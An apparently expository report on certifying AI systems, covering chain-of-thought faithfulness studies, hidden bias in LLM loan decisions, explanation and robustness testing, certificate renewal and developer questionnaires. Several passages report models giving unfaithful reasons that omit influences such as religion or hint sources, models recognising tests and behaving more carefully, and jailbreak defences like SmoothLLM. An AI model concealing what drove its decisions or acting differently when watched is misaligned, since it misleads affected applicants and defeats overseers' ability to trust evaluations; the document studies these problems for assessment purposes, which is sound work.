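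Models can also give unfaithful reasons when the prompt contains no planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models separately whether X was bigger than Y and whether Y was bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both questions and gave a plausible argument for each answer. The rate reached 13 percent for one model but was only 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. That low rate doesn't make up for the poor result with hints, because the two experiments measure different failures.

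In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the hint experiment on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 percent, nearly twice its 2025 figure. But Young used more explicit hints and probably a looser definition of acknowledgement, so the increase isn't good evidence that the model had improved.

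The person affected by a decision may see only the final answer, where acknowledgement was much rarer. In a rough keyword count, it appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning but only 28.6 percent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. An assessor who read the reasoning could therefore rate a system as transparent even though its users never saw the acknowledgement.

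The score also depends heavily on which classifier marks the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three automated classifiers to the same data and got overall faithfulness rates of 74.4, 82.6 and 69.7 percent. Agreement between classifiers beyond chance was as low as 0.06 for hints that appealed to an expert's opinion. The main reason was that some classifiers accepted any mention of the hint, while others required the reasoning to depend on it. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under one classifier, with 98.9 percent, and seventh under another, with 68.3 percent. With a pass mark of 80 percent, it would have been certified under the first but not the second.

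Newer models have the same weakness. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, with cues about a user's preferences. Each cue appeared either in the user's message or in material that a tool returned, such as emails or browsing history. When answers followed the preference, every model's reasoning mentioned the decision to follow it less often if the cue came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and warning the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap. Neither Gema and colleagues nor Young tested the leading closed models. But the pattern matters for any lender whose agent collects an applicant's records itself, because a test with hints typed into the prompt would probably make the agent's reasoning look more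 complete than it is.

### What this looks like in lending

Lending experiments have found the same problem without trick questions. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave seven language models 2,500 synthetic loan applications in pairs that differed in one respect. Adding a sentence that linked the applicant to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. Where the decision changed, its explanation mentioned religion only 12.4 percent of the time. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one application and an acceptable risk in the other. Each explanation would have looked reasonable to someone who saw only that application.

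For *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues made 8,373 pairs from real American mortgage applications. The finances in each pair were identical, but one version came from a neighbourhood with a large minority population and the other from a mostly white one. Four small language models approved or refused each version and chose from nine standard reasons for refusal.

Mistral-7B refused the two versions of each application at nearly the same rate, so it would have looked fair on most measures that compare decisions. But when it refused both versions of an application from a mainly Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3 percent of the originals and 7.7 percent of the versions with the white neighbourhood. A finance-specific model cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, although the applications contained no credit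 history. Across the four models, instructions to avoid bias widened the disparity in the use of "Other".

Agarwal and colleagues used models much smaller than a lender would probably choose, and left out facts underwriters normally have, such as credit scores. The models may therefore have relied more on the neighbourhood than they would in practice. The experiment is still a good design for an assessor, because it checks the stated reasons against facts the assessor controls. It is also legally useful, because Regulation B, an American lending rule, requires lenders to give specific, principal reasons for a refusal, and an unexplained "Other" comes close to breaking that rule.

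### One refusal, recorded three ways

If the missed payment counted against the applicant who scored 1 belonged to another customer, the applicant should have scored 6 and received the loan. The bank might send any of the notices below. The results are expectations, not measurements.

| Notice | Does the bank give reasons? | Can applicants predict the effect of a change? | Can they correct the error? |
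|---|---|---|---|
| "You did not meet our criteria." | Yes | No better than before | Unlikely |
| "Missed payments counted most against you." | Yes | Somewhat better | Only if they ask to see the file |
| "Your file shows one missed payment, in March. Without it we would have approved you. To dispute it, call this number." | Yes | Yes, for this change | Likely |

All three notices would earn the same points on a yes-or-no question about informing data subjects, like the one in the Responsible AI Institute's scheme. A stricter assessor might reject the vaguest notice, but the other two would still score the same, though only one gives the applicant a good chance of getting the loan.

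An assessor can test prediction with the two-phase design in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). People first see an application, the decision and a changed version of the application, and predict the new decision. They then predict again with the explanation. The score is the improvement, since most people already know that missed payments hurt an application. If participants got 55 percent of the answers right without the explanation and 75 percent with it, the score would be 20 points. A control group that answers twice without the explanation would show how much of the gain came from practice.

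To test whether applicants can challenge a refusal, the assessor must plant known errors in some of the files. Participants play the applicant, read the notice and decide whether to dispute the refusal. The assessor counts how many errors the bank corrects and how many sound decisions it reverses, because otherwise a bank could get full marks by reversing every disputed refusal. The result covers the bank's appeals staff as well as its notice. This suits the OECD's fourth clause, because an applicant who finds an error gains nothing if nobody at the bank will fix it.

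### Whether user tests should decide the score

Researchers seldom test explanations on people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainability and related topics, 128 of which included a study with people. Many of the others may not have needed one, but a scheme owner would still have little previous work to copy.

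Cost is part of the reason. An assessor needs about 100 people to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share of applicants who answer a question correctly, and about 400 to estimate it to within five. Each group the result should cover, such as people reading the notice in a second language, needs its own sample of that size. A large bank can afford this for its loan model, but it is much less affordable for a small firm that changes its product every month.

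Asking people which explanation they prefer is easier than testing whether they understand the model. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) studied how 41 people judged explanations in credit scenarios over two days. Its results can help a bank suggest changes that applicants find acceptable, but they don't show whether applicants understood the model. Lipton warned that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy people may produce plausible but misleading ones.

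Another cheap option is to use a language model in place of the applicant. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) told one to act as a person with little knowledge of statistics and predict whether an output would rise, fall or stay about the same. The paper concluded that explanations written by language models encouraged trust more than they helped with decisions. An assessor could run thousands of such trials overnight, but would first have to show that the model makes the same mistakes as real applicants.

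The choice of stand-in can reverse the result. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained language models to explain their own odd behaviour and mistakes, then gave the explanations to five other models that had to predict what the trained models would do. The explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because they were confident and specific but often wrong. If people differ in the same way, a notice could pass a test on inexperienced borrowers and fail one on mortgage brokers. A bank therefore can't assume that a score from one group of customers applies to another.

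A true explanation can mislead too. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that an income of $40,000 would have been enough, which is correct for the simple model above (8 − 5 = 3). The applicant spends a year reaching that income but takes on a car loan in the meantime. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that people naturally assume such advice will still hold if other details change, which can be false for complex models. A prediction test would catch this only if some of its questions changed several details at once.

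Explanations that are simply false will often fail a prediction test, because people who believe them will predict the wrong decisions. But the test can miss small influences. Suppose a notice mentions only debt and income, while religion shifts the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4. Someone who trusted the notice would predict that changing the applicant's religion makes no difference, and could be right about 96 times in 100. The notice would easily pass the test even though it omits a factor that the bank may have no right to use.

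An assessor can look for such factors without any participants by changing one detail at a time across thousands of applications, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. That would check whether the explanation is true, while the user test checks whether people can use it. A scheme would need a separate pass mark for each, because averaging the two results would again let a clear and persuasive notice make up for a false one. Even if an explanation passed both tests, a hidden factor could remain. When Arcuschin and colleagues planted 40 hidden biases in a model, their method missed six, and it can test only for factors that a person or a model has suggested.

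## Whether robustness can be scored, and how long a result lasts

An assessor can count how often a system fails, which makes robustness look easier to score than explainability. But a system is robust only to particular problems, and software that copes well with fog may still be easy to fool on purpose. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) discusses several such problems in navigation software that recognises ships from camera images. The table adds examples from lending.

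| Robust to | Ship recognition | Lending | A possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Bad weather blurs the image | An applicant makes typing errors | Add realistic errors and count the changed outputs |
| Changed data | A ship moves from the Antarctic to warm waters | A recession changes who applies | Use recent cases from the new setting |
| Unusual cases | A vessel belongs to a type with few training images | An applicant earns money in three currencies | Collect rare cases on purpose |
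| Deliberate attack | Someone makes tiny changes to the pixels | An applicant words the form to mislead the model | Ask skilled people to break the system |

A good result in one row is weak evidence about the others, so a single robustness score could let strong results hide weak ones, as a total across the OECD principles could. The result also depends on the task. Adel and colleagues point out that telling a boat from an island requires a less detailed image than identifying the type of boat, so the same software could pass a fog test for the first task and fail it for the second.

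### An exact meaning of "certified"

Researchers who study attacks use "certified" in a much stricter sense than certification bodies do. They mean a mathematical guarantee that no alteration below a certain size can change a system's answer. One of the main methods is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest guarantee possible without further assumptions about the classifier. For an image, it works as follows:

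1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every colour value. The standard deviation of the noise is σ, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1.
2. Run an ordinary classifier on all the copies and take the most common label as the answer.
3. Call the share of copies with that label pA, and the share with the second most common label pB.
4. Calculate the radius R, the size of alteration below which the answer cannot change:

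R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, converts a share into a number of standard deviations. A share of 50 percent gives 0, 99 percent gives 2.33 and 1 percent gives −2.33. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, then R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. No alteration smaller than that can change the answer, even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier.

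The guarantee holds because an alteration moves every noisy copy by the same distance. In the worst case, an alteration of size 0.5 would lower the leading label's share from 99 to about 91 percent. The alteration would have to reach 1.16 to lower the share to 50 percent, where another label could overtake it.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same shares but makes images harder to recognise. In Cohen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67 percent at σ = 0.25 to 44 percent at σ = 1. Cohen and colleagues also had to estimate the shares from a sample. They used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and a cautious estimate of pA, which left at most a 0.1 percent chance that the stated radius was wrong.

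### How little the guarantee covers

The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the colour values. An alteration of size 1 could change one value by the full 255 steps that a typical image file allows, or a thousand values by about 8 steps each. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. Brightening all of them by a single step is an alteration of size 1.52, which is outside the radius of 1.16. The classifier would probably still label the image correctly, but the guarantee doesn't cover even this invisible change, let alone fog or a tilted camera.

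The guarantee also doesn't show that the answer is right. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that always returns the same label with the same confidence. Every answer would get a certificate, and most would be wrong. An image that someone has already altered can also get one, and its radius may then measure how far the image is from being classified correctly. Cullen and colleagues add that publishing the radius can help attackers by showing them where not to search. They warn that such certificates may provide "security theater" if users take them for general protection.

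Even distance is hard to define for a loan model, because someone would have to decide whether $10,000 of income is a larger change than one missed payment. A dishonest applicant also has no reason to keep a lie small, whereas someone altering a photograph usually wants the change to go unnoticed.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that the usual noise doesn't suit language models, because they process separate units of text, and 0.3 can't be added to a word. To stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, SmoothLLM instead changes random characters in several copies of a prompt, runs the model on each and takes a majority vote. Its guarantee assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of characters in the attacker's added text have changed.

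In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested this assumption on two small language models and found that it rarely holds. Attacks succeeded less often as more characters changed, but some still worked. They therefore replaced the assumption with a success rate estimated from known attacks. This makes the guarantee more realistic, but it gives up the main attraction of randomized smoothing for images, a guarantee that holds against attacks nobody has invented yet.

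### Where the method stands now

The method has improved a great deal on images. Researchers measure it by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a system labels correctly with a radius of at least a given size. On ImageNet at radius 1, certified accuracy rose from 37 percent in 2019 (Cohen and colleagues) to 51 percent in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) and 64 percent in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025). At radius 3, it rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 29 percent in the paper by Hedayatnia and colleagues.

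These figures come from only 100 images, so the 64 percent has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. Adel and colleagues, who work at the UK's national measurement institute, regard any measurement without a stated uncertainty as incomplete. A robustness score on a certificate should state its uncertainty too.

The samples are small partly because certification is slow. The original method took 110 seconds per image, so certifying a million images would take one graphics processor about three and a half years. Lei and colleagues' fastest version takes 6 seconds per image, while one rival method they tested took 52 minutes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports another method that is nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing.

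A different approach avoids sampling. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built a network whose output can't change faster than its input, so the top label's lead over the runner-up gives a radius within which the label can't change. They argue that even a 0.1 percent chance of a false guarantee is too high for security-critical uses. But their largest model labelled only 41 percent of unaltered images correctly, and its certified accuracy at radius 1 was 22.4 percent.

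Even the best of these figures applies only to a set of test images, so a hospital that wanted a guarantee for a new scan would have to run the procedure on that scan. Cullen and colleagues consider the methods far from ready for everyday products, so a scheme owner couldn't base a general robustness certificate on them today.

### What a clean test record proves

Most assessors have to rely on ordinary testing, in which they run the system on a number of cases and count the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

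p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Cohen and colleagues use the same type of bound when every noisy copy of an image gets the same label. For 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3 percent. The table shows how many failures this would allow in ten million decisions.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million uses |
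|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | About 10 |

The real number of failures may be much lower, or even zero. But if 20 loan models each failed 0.3 percent of the time, about one of them would still pass 1,000 tests in a row. A developer could exploit this by taking a fresh set of tests after every failed attempt. Even with a model that fails this often, the developer would have a better than even chance of a clean record within 14 attempts, without improving the model. The result therefore means little unless the assessor also reports the earlier attempts.

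The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If an assessor writes 50 applications and makes 20 near-copies of each, the model will probably handle all the copies of an application the same way. The 1,000 tests may then give little more information than 50 independent ones, for which the upper bound is about 6 percent.

The tests must also be representative of real use. If 1 percent of a bank's applicants are self-employed, a representative sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them. Ten clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent for that group. The bank could have strong evidence about its applicants as a whole but almost none about the unusual cases. An assessor can add more self-employed applicants to the sample, but must then report their results separately or weight them to match their real share of applicants.

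Even with a perfect sample, scoring robustness requires agreement on what counts as a failure. Software that labels a ship as an island has clearly failed. But whether refusing a loan was a failure may depend on facts the bank will never learn, such as whether the applicant would have repaid.

### Why attackers break the calculation

The upper bound describes how often a system fails on cases that arrive in the same way as the test cases, but an attacker doesn't choose cases that way. If one application in a million triggers a fault, ten million ordinary applications will trigger it about ten times. A dishonest broker who discovers the fault, however, can trigger it with every client's application. The failure rate measured in testing was accurate, but it no longer predicts how often the same model will fail.

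Cullen and colleagues note that the defender is also at a disadvantage because an attacker needs only one method that works. Cohen and colleagues point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. A thousand failed attacks therefore show that particular people using particular methods didn't succeed, but they don't cap the success rate at 0.3 percent for the next attacker, who may have read about the earlier attempts.

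Attack tests are still worth doing. An assessor can report how long the attackers worked, how much access they had, which methods they tried and how often they succeeded. A buyer could reasonably prefer a chatbot that withstood three weeks of expert attacks to one that failed within an hour. But these results measure effort, and a scheme that converted them into a percentage would make them look like the failure rates above.

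### When a model recognises the test

Evaluators increasingly found in 2025 and 2026 that advanced language models can recognise when they are being tested. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that a model may then adjust its behaviour, so ordinary test results could understate the risk in real use. They cite METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, for the view that testing capabilities before release is no longer enough by itself.

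If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, which isn't always the case, the test cases are no longer representative, however carefully the assessor sampled them. Suppose a customer-service agent recognises 900 of 1,000 tests and is unusually careful in those. Only the other 100 show how it normally behaves. If those are all clean, the upper bound on its normal failure rate is about 3 percent, rather than the 0.3 percent that 1,000 clean representative tests would give. If the agent recognises every test, the results give no upper bound on that rate.

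The assessor usually can't tell which 100 tests to count. A model's written reasoning may mention the test, but it often leaves out things that influenced the answer, as the experiments with hints showed. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because the model will recognise those too.

An assessor can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on real customer requests and connecting the agent to realistic copies of the company's systems. The assessor can also examine a random sample of the agent's real work after release. Real work won't include every dangerous situation, and some failures will harm someone before the assessor sees them. But if a model recognises tests, a sample of its real work is better evidence of how it normally behaves than good laboratory results. A simple loan model can't recognise tests, so assessors have reason to treat test results differently for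 different kinds of system rather than discard them all.

### How long a result lasts

A test result applies to the version and conditions tested. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that even a flawless evaluation before release describes a system at a single moment, while the data and the way people use it keep changing. They note that the United States has no general requirement for organisations to check that a system still meets the conditions under which it was approved. A voluntary certificate would have to impose that requirement itself.

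The Responsible AI Institute's 2022 scheme renewed certificates once a year. A bank that updates its model every month would use eleven untested versions between assessments. If the bank rents the model from another company, that company may make some changes without the bank knowing. AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, requires retesting every quarter, which would still miss two of every three monthly versions.

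The interval between tests determines how long a new fault can go unnoticed. If a fault is equally likely to appear at any time and only scheduled tests can reveal it, it will last six months on average under annual testing and six weeks under quarterly testing. In a system that makes ten million decisions a year, a fault that affects 1 percent of decisions would cause about 50,000 failures under annual testing and 12,500 under quarterly testing.

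A result can also become outdated without any change to the software. Suppose a loan model fails on 0.1 percent of salaried applicants and 5 percent of self-employed ones. If 2 percent of applicants are self-employed, the overall failure rate is about 0.2 percent. If a recession raises their share to 20 percent, the overall rate rises to about 1.1 percent, even though the model treats each applicant as before.

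Adel and colleagues describe a solution to a similar problem in measuring temperature. Thermocouples, which are electrical thermometers, become inaccurate after long exposure to heat, and users can't tell by how much. The National Physical Laboratory developed one containing a small piece of metal that melts at a known temperature, so the reading when it melts shows the error. Similarly, a bank could run a fixed set of applications with known correct answers through the model every day.

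This would reveal many changes in the model, but not a change in the applicants. To detect that, the bank would also have to monitor incoming applications. The fixed set would also become less useful if the developer used it to correct the model. A developer that fixes each failure on the same 1,000 applications will eventually get a perfect score, but that score will be weak evidence of how the model handles other applications.

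### Which changes should void a certificate

When a system changes, the certifier should withdraw only the results whose assumptions the change has broken. Voiding the whole certificate after every change would be simple, but a developer might then delay an urgent security repair to keep its certificate, and correcting a spelling mistake on a help page would trigger a full assessment.

| Change | What the old results no longer support | Reasonable response |
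|---|---|---|
| A new or retrained model | Claims about how the system behaves | Repeat the behavioural tests before applying the certificate to the new version |
| A new tool, such as the ability to make payments | Claims about the harm the system can do | Test the tool alone and together with the existing ones |
| A new use or group of users | The claim that the tests were representative | Exclude the new use until an assessor has tested it |
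| A gradual change in the data | The same claim, but with no clear date on which it failed | Suspend the certificate when the data passes a limit set in advance |
| A newly published attack | Claims about resistance to attack | Try the attack and suspend the certificate if it works |

New tools deserve particular attention because they can make an existing fault much more serious. A chatbot that misreads an account number gives a wrong answer, but once it can make payments, the same mistake can send money to a stranger. The failure rate may stay at 0.3 percent while the harm from each failure grows. The Responsible AI Institute's later argument, that changes in an agent's abilities should trigger a review, is therefore sounder than its earlier reliance on the calendar alone.

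Someone also has to decide whether a change is large enough to require reassessment. The developer knows most about the change but has a reason to call it minor. A scheme can reduce this conflict of interest by specifying in advance which changes trigger reassessment and requiring the developer to record every change to the model, its instructions, its tools and its permitted uses. For small changes, the scheme could automatically run secret test cases to determine whether a fuller assessment is necessary.

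An assessor can't simply add up test results from different versions of a system. If twelve monthly versions each pass 1,000 tests, the bank can't claim 12,000 clean tests for the latest one unless it can show that the updates left the relevant behaviour unchanged. Otherwise the upper bound for the version now in use is still 0.3 percent. A developer that updates its system often must therefore test every version heavily or accept a weaker claim about each.

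## Whether questionnaires change what AI developers do

A questionnaire that measures fairness, explainability and robustness badly could still be worth using if answering it led developers to build better systems. A bank that has to describe how it explains loan refusals might discover that it doesn't explain them, and start doing so. Researchers have tested parts of this idea, but they measured very different things. After an engineer notices a problem, several more steps have to follow before any loan applicant benefits.

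| What researchers measured | What it would mean for a loan model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | An engineer notices that the training records include few self-employed people | A few small studies, mostly encouraging |
| Stated intentions | The engineer says they would raise the problem | A randomised experiment on a code of ethics found no effect, but could have missed a moderate one |
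| Documents | The bank publishes a record of the gap | Good evidence that scores and laws produce some documents, and that many organisations still publish nothing |
| Changes to the system | The bank collects better records and retrains the model | Fairly good evidence for published test results, but not for questionnaires |
| Effects on people | The bank wrongly refuses fewer self-employed applicants | None of the studies below measured this |

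Few of these studies tested the kind of scored questionnaire a certifier uses. Most tested something related, such as a code of ethics or a standard form describing a dataset, so they are only indirect evidence about certificates.

### Awareness

A datasheet is a document in which the people who assembled a dataset answer standard questions about its origin, contents and suitable uses. *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) tested whether datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems. Boyd asked 23 machine-learning engineers, eight of them students, to imagine building a facial recognition system to identify repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour for a chain of jewellery shops. They had about 25 minutes to examine 171 photographs and plan the work while thinking aloud. Boyd had chosen the photographs so that 71 percent showed men and 89 percent showed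 people who appeared to be white.

Boyd randomly gave 11 of the engineers a datasheet as well. Seven of these 11 (64 percent) raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the other 12 (33 percent). The difference is large, but the sample is very small. Even if the datasheet had no effect, random assignment would favour the datasheet group by at least this much about 15 percent of the time.

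The datasheet also gave the engineers part of the answer by acknowledging that the photographs came from a mainly white and male source. Developers who fill in a certifier's questionnaire have to find such problems themselves, and they have a reason to describe them mildly. One engineer in Boyd's experiment had dismissed questions about privacy, but then read that nobody had analysed how using the photographs might affect the people in them. "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable," the engineer said. The engineer was reacting to an honest "no" on the datasheet, which a developer seeking a certificate would rather not write.

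The interviews afterwards were more encouraging for questionnaires. All 12 engineers without a datasheet eventually named at least one ethical problem, though five did so only when Boyd asked directly about ethical or legal issues. A direct question was therefore enough to make people voice concerns they had kept to themselves or hadn't thought about. But Boyd warned that people who see the same question on every form may start answering "no" out of habit, and suggested asking at irregular intervals. A certification scheme that asks much the same questions every year could have this problem.

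Engineers who noticed a problem didn't always think of a sensible solution. Two considered darkening photographs of light-skinned people instead of collecting photographs of dark-skinned people, although one then doubted the idea because facial features differ too. The four engineers who considered replacing the dataset all had the datasheet. That is encouraging, but the exercise ended before anyone built anything, and Boyd had too little data to compare the two groups' decisions properly.

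Fairness toolkits are more hands-on software packages that calculate fairness measures and adjust models to reduce gaps between groups. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, interviewed 30 practitioners about how they would develop a model. Participants new to toolkits did one task before a toolkit tutorial and another after it. Balayn and colleagues compared how these participants approached the two tasks, and compared them with participants who already knew one of two toolkits, FairLearn or AIF360.

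The toolkits made people more aware of statistical fairness methods and more likely to use them. They didn't change how much people thought about other harms, such as poor working conditions for the people who label data, or about whether to build the system at all. Balayn and colleagues also found that toolkits could foster a "checkbox culture", in which practitioners applied the methods without considering their limits.

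The positive result is weaker than it sounds, because people who have just taken a tutorial on fairness are likely to mention fairness in the next task. Participants were also volunteers, and Balayn and colleagues recruited some of them through the toolkits' own discussion channels. The lack of any effect on other harms is more informative. If questionnaires work the same way, developers will think about the listed topics and little else, and a scheme with no questions about environmental effects won't prompt anyone to consider them.

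### Stated intentions

Codes of ethics are the oldest tool of this kind in computing. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, adopted one in 1972 and says the code should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. It updated the code in 2018, for the first time since 1992. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the new version on 63 students and 105 professional developers.

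Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as a lead developer. Researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the rest only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose what they would do in 11 situations, most based on real questions from an online forum for programmers. Two resembled famous scandals, including Volkswagen's use of software that reduced a car's emissions only when it detected a test.

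The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals, though the data were noisy. In one situation about intellectual property, 71 percent of the professionals with the code chose the first option, compared with 50 percent of those without it. Among students the figures were 45 and 47 percent, so the difference among professionals may well have been chance.

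The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, the researchers would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the code shifted an evenly divided choice by roughly 27 percentage points. They rightly corrected for 11 comparisons, which made detection harder still. In some situations the code also had little room to help. In one, a developer had to choose between taking source code home on a personal drive and staying late at the office, and 32 of the 34 students without the code already chose to stay late.

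The comparison group also limits the result, because those participants had been told that their new employer valued ethics. The experiment therefore shows that the ACM's text added little to a general appeal to ethics, which is a harder test than comparing it with no guidance. Among the studies of other occupations that McNamara and colleagues cite, six found that people with a code made fewer unethical decisions and two found no significant effect.

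None of the nineteen students who later mentioned the Volkswagen scandal had said they would write the test-evading software. The other students were significantly more willing to write it. This wasn't a randomised comparison, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. But it suggests that a concrete case might influence developers more than a general principle does. Scheme owners could test this cheaply by adding real incidents to their questions.

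All these answers were about imaginary situations. McNamara and colleagues had first tried asking people about their own ethical decisions at work, but found them reluctant to discuss those in person. In Fischer and colleagues' interviews about AI labels, seeing a model's energy use also led people to say they would pay more attention to sustainability, but nobody checked whether they later chose more efficient models.

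### Why good intentions get lost at work

Organisations can prevent developers from acting on what they notice. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a fairness checklist. They held 14 interviews and then 27 workshops, revising the checklist in response to participants' comments.

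Most companies had no formal process for fairness, so it depended on individuals who happened to care. One described having to be an "annoying squeaky wheel" to get anything considered, and others worried that speaking up would harm their careers. Participants hoped that a checklist would make raising a concern a normal part of the job. This had already happened with accessibility for disabled users at one company, where unresolved accessibility problems now stopped a product's release.

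Some participants also feared that teams would do the minimum needed to tick each box, or would manipulate any numerical target without making the system fairer. Others compared the idea with security checklists that had given people false confidence. Participants expected that consulting the people a system affects and monitoring fairness after release would be especially difficult. These tasks would also provide the most direct evidence of harm, so a questionnaire might be least effective at getting teams to collect that evidence.

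Madaio and colleagues wrote checklist items meant to start a discussion, so that teams would not just tick boxes. The items include instructions to "define fairness criteria" and to "scrutinize" the system's purpose, but they set no thresholds. This design may well be better for improving a product, but it is poor for certification. Turning the items into yes-or-no questions would make them easier for a scheme owner to score, but much of the discussion would be lost.

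General checklists also have to fit very different products. Madaio, Chen and colleagues point out in a follow-up study, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, that resources designed for every use can lack the detail a team needs to apply them. A common list would still give developers a shared starting point, which they seem to lack. In *Harmful Impacts of ML*, Balayn and Gadiraju found no standard in what developers worry about or what they do to prevent harm.

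The interviews and workshops recorded expectations, and Madaio and colleagues planned to try the checklist with working teams later. But they help explain why a gain in awareness can shrink before it reaches a product. Suppose the increase in Boyd's experiment, about 30 percentage points, were real and held in ordinary work. If half of the engineers who noticed a problem told a manager, and half of those managers let them fix it, the share of problems fixed would rise by only about 8 points (30 × 0.5 × 0.5). A questionnaire that made it safer to speak up could increase the share of engineers who tell a manager, and tying managers' bonuses to fairness might increase the share of managers who allow the fix.

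### Documents

The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closer to a scored certification scheme. Since 2023, researchers led by Stanford University have used it to score companies on what they disclose about foundation models, the large models that developers build other products on. Each edition has 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the wages it pays people who prepare its data. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the best scores in the first edition were between 47 and 54, and the worst was 12.

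| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original set | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | Original set | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Revised set | 40 |

Scoring companies in public may have made them more open, but it may not explain the whole 21-point rise. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* applied the same indicators only six months after the first edition, and few other causes would act that quickly. However, the researchers searched for public information themselves in 2023, then asked developers to submit reports in 2024, so some of the rise may reflect better reporting of information that was already public but hard to find. The two averages also cover different groups of companies.

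The later fall is hard to interpret too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that earlier progress has deteriorated and companies are especially secretive about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models after release. But the project's site, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the researchers had made several indicators harder and scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney.

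The newcomers can't account for the whole fall. With an average of 40 across 13 companies, even if all four newcomers had scored zero, the other nine would have averaged 58, the same as the 2024 average. Any points the newcomers earned would put the others below that. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31, and Mistral from 55 to 18. It is unclear how much of this came from harder questions and how much from greater secrecy. The researchers could find out by scoring the companies' 2025 disclosures against the original indicators.

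A certification scheme that regularly revises its questions, as the Responsible AI Institute's did, would have the same difficulty showing that its certificate holders were improving. It could keep a fixed set of questions alongside the new ones to track improvement.

Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives. If so, a public score alone puts little pressure on companies. More disclosure would also not necessarily mean better conduct, because a company earns the point for wages by publishing the figure, however low it is.

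New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The summary compares selection rates between groups, much as the four-fifths rule does. But the law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a very unequal result and keep using the tool.

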